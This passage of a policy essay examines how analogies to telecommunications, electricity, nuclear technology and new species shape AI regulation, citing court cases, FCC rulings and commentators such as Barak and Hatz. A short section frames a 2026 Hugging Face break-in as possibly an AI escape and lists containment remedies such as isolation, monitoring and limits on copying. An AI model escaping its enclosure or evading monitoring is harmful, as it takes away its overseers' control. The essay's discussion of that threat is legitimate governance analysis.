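American rules for internet service provide a better test, because many of a provider's duties depended on a single classification. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which carries customers' messages unchanged, from an "information service", which stores or processes information. Providers of the first are common carriers, with many of the duties of a telephone company, while providers of the second have few of those duties. Internet access has features of both services.

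In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission classified cable internet as an information service. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2005, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X*, and the justices argued largely through comparisons. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, wrote that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to customers' homes can't claim not to offer delivery. In his view, cable companies likewise offered a delivery service along with their other services. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, asked whether the parts of internet service were integrated, like those of a car, or separate, like a pet and its leash. He found the law ambiguous and left the choice to the commission.

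The commission then reclassified internet access as a telecommunications service in 2015, went back to the old classification in 2017, and restored the 2015 classification in 2024. An appeals court struck down the 2024 change in January 2025, six months after the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

The classification had real effects, since the 2015 rules barred providers from blocking lawful websites, slowing them down, or charging them for faster delivery. But the comparison with telephone companies doesn't seem to have persuaded many commissioners, who had all heard the arguments on both sides. Democrats held the majority in 2015 and 2024, Republicans held it in 2002 and 2017, and each majority chose the category that led to the rules it wanted.

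In 2015 the commission also declined to set prices, although the classification gave it the power to do so. Lawmakers who treated AI developers as utilities could likewise choose to apply only some of the rules for utilities.

Comparisons probably matter more to judges, who have to apply old laws to new technology. One unsettled question is whether a chatbot is more like a search engine or an author. American law protects websites from most liability for what other people post. Maas thinks a chatbot might share some of that protection if courts treat it as a search engine, but its developer could be liable for false statements if courts treat the answers as the company's own content. Comparing AI to electricity doesn't help with this question because electricity doesn't make statements.

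The law can also use several comparisons at once. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that the American tax authorities treat Bitcoin as property and the regulator of commodity markets treats it as a commodity, while some other digital assets count as securities. They regard this as a sign of confusion, and it does create extra legal work. But the two agencies don't need to use the same category, since the tax authorities want to know whether someone has made a taxable gain and the market regulator wants to know whether someone has committed fraud.

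### Nuclear inspectors and escaped animals

People who compare AI with nuclear technology tend to propose very different policies from those who compare it with electricity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many consider an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Others would control advanced chips as governments control uranium. Within countries, some would make developers show that certain risks are below a fixed level, much as American reactor operators must satisfy a regulator to get a licence.

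Hatz also sets out the main objections. Inspectors can measure nuclear material, but software is hard to detect and changes quickly. Private companies dominate AI, and people agree much less about its dangers than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima. Chips are easier to control than software because few firms make them, but they emit no radiation that detectors could pick up. Controls on chips may also fail once somebody publishes a trained model, a problem that uranium doesn't have.

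Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, partly because failures in one field can serve as warnings in another. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in America's lead. Anyone drafting an AI treaty can check whether China would have the same objection, even if AI has little in common with uranium. But Hatz chose works whose authors had already looked to nuclear history for lessons, so the review can't show whether they would have had better ideas starting from aviation or electricity.

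Describing AI as a new species leads more naturally to containment. People would keep it enclosed, limit how far it can multiply, and study its behaviour before letting it out. The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to this comparison in his essay *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023). He argues that intelligence and the pursuit of one's own goals developed together in humans but need not do so in AI. He also expects some future AI systems to be like individual creatures, but doubts that most will be.

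Barak's other objection is that the comparison encourages people to rank minds on one scale, with AI eventually above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. He expects a long period in which AI is better than people at some things and worse at others. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents managed the engineering but not the research, which still fits that expectation.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the three comparisons differ in practice.

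| If AI is like | The break-in was like | The obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A fault in the wiring | Better insulation and product testing |
| Nuclear technology | A breach of safeguards | Outside inspectors and control of key materials |
| A new species | An escape | Stronger enclosures and limits on copying |

OpenAI's stricter isolation and closer monitoring, together with the outside investigation, fit parts of all three rows. A company or government can combine such remedies without deciding what AI most resembles, and can judge each by whether it would have prevented the incident.

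### Whether anyone can do without comparisons

Barak is suspicious of any article that uses an analogy to argue that AI is nothing new or that it will certainly cause some result. One of his examples is the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry, compressed copy of the web. A model is much smaller than the text it learned from, but Chiang went on to ask what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original, when ChatGPT already had 100 million users.

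Barak would limit a comparison to one aspect of AI, or to particular systems used in a particular way. "AI is like electricity" would become something like "AI data centres, like power stations, need enough capacity for their busiest hour". An engineer can check that claim against a company's records, and it does not imply that AI agents have no goals.

Some critics would go further and stop using analogies as arguments, because people tend to choose whichever one suits the conclusion they already hold. A speaker who wants to reassure an audience can mention electricity, one who wants to alarm it can mention nuclear weapons, and either may leave out cases that point the other way. A fairer method is to choose the cases by a rule before looking at how they turned out. For example, someone forecasting how long AI will take to raise productivity could include every new source of factory power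 since 1700, which would probably make the forecast less precise but more honest. Electricity took about four decades to transform American factories, and steam took longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam had its largest effect on British productivity growth after 1850, more than eighty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

Even this method depends on a comparison, since the forecaster has to decide that sources of power are the right cases to compare with AI. Predicting AI's progress from recent trends assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn against an "analogy trap" and propose treating some AI systems as a new kind of actor alongside people, states and companies. But they borrow checks and balances from constitutional law to control these systems.

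Maas accepts that analogies may be hard to avoid and recommends asking what each one leaves out and which other comparisons were available. Plain definitions can influence people too. He cites research finding that AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by its likeness to human performance, which may direct their attention towards future threats.

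Barak uses comparisons himself. He thinks human learning is a better guide than traditional statistics to how neural networks learn. This comparison suggests that a network, like a school pupil, should learn much better if given easy material before hard material. When he wrote the essay, he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this, so he kept the comparison without relying on that prediction.
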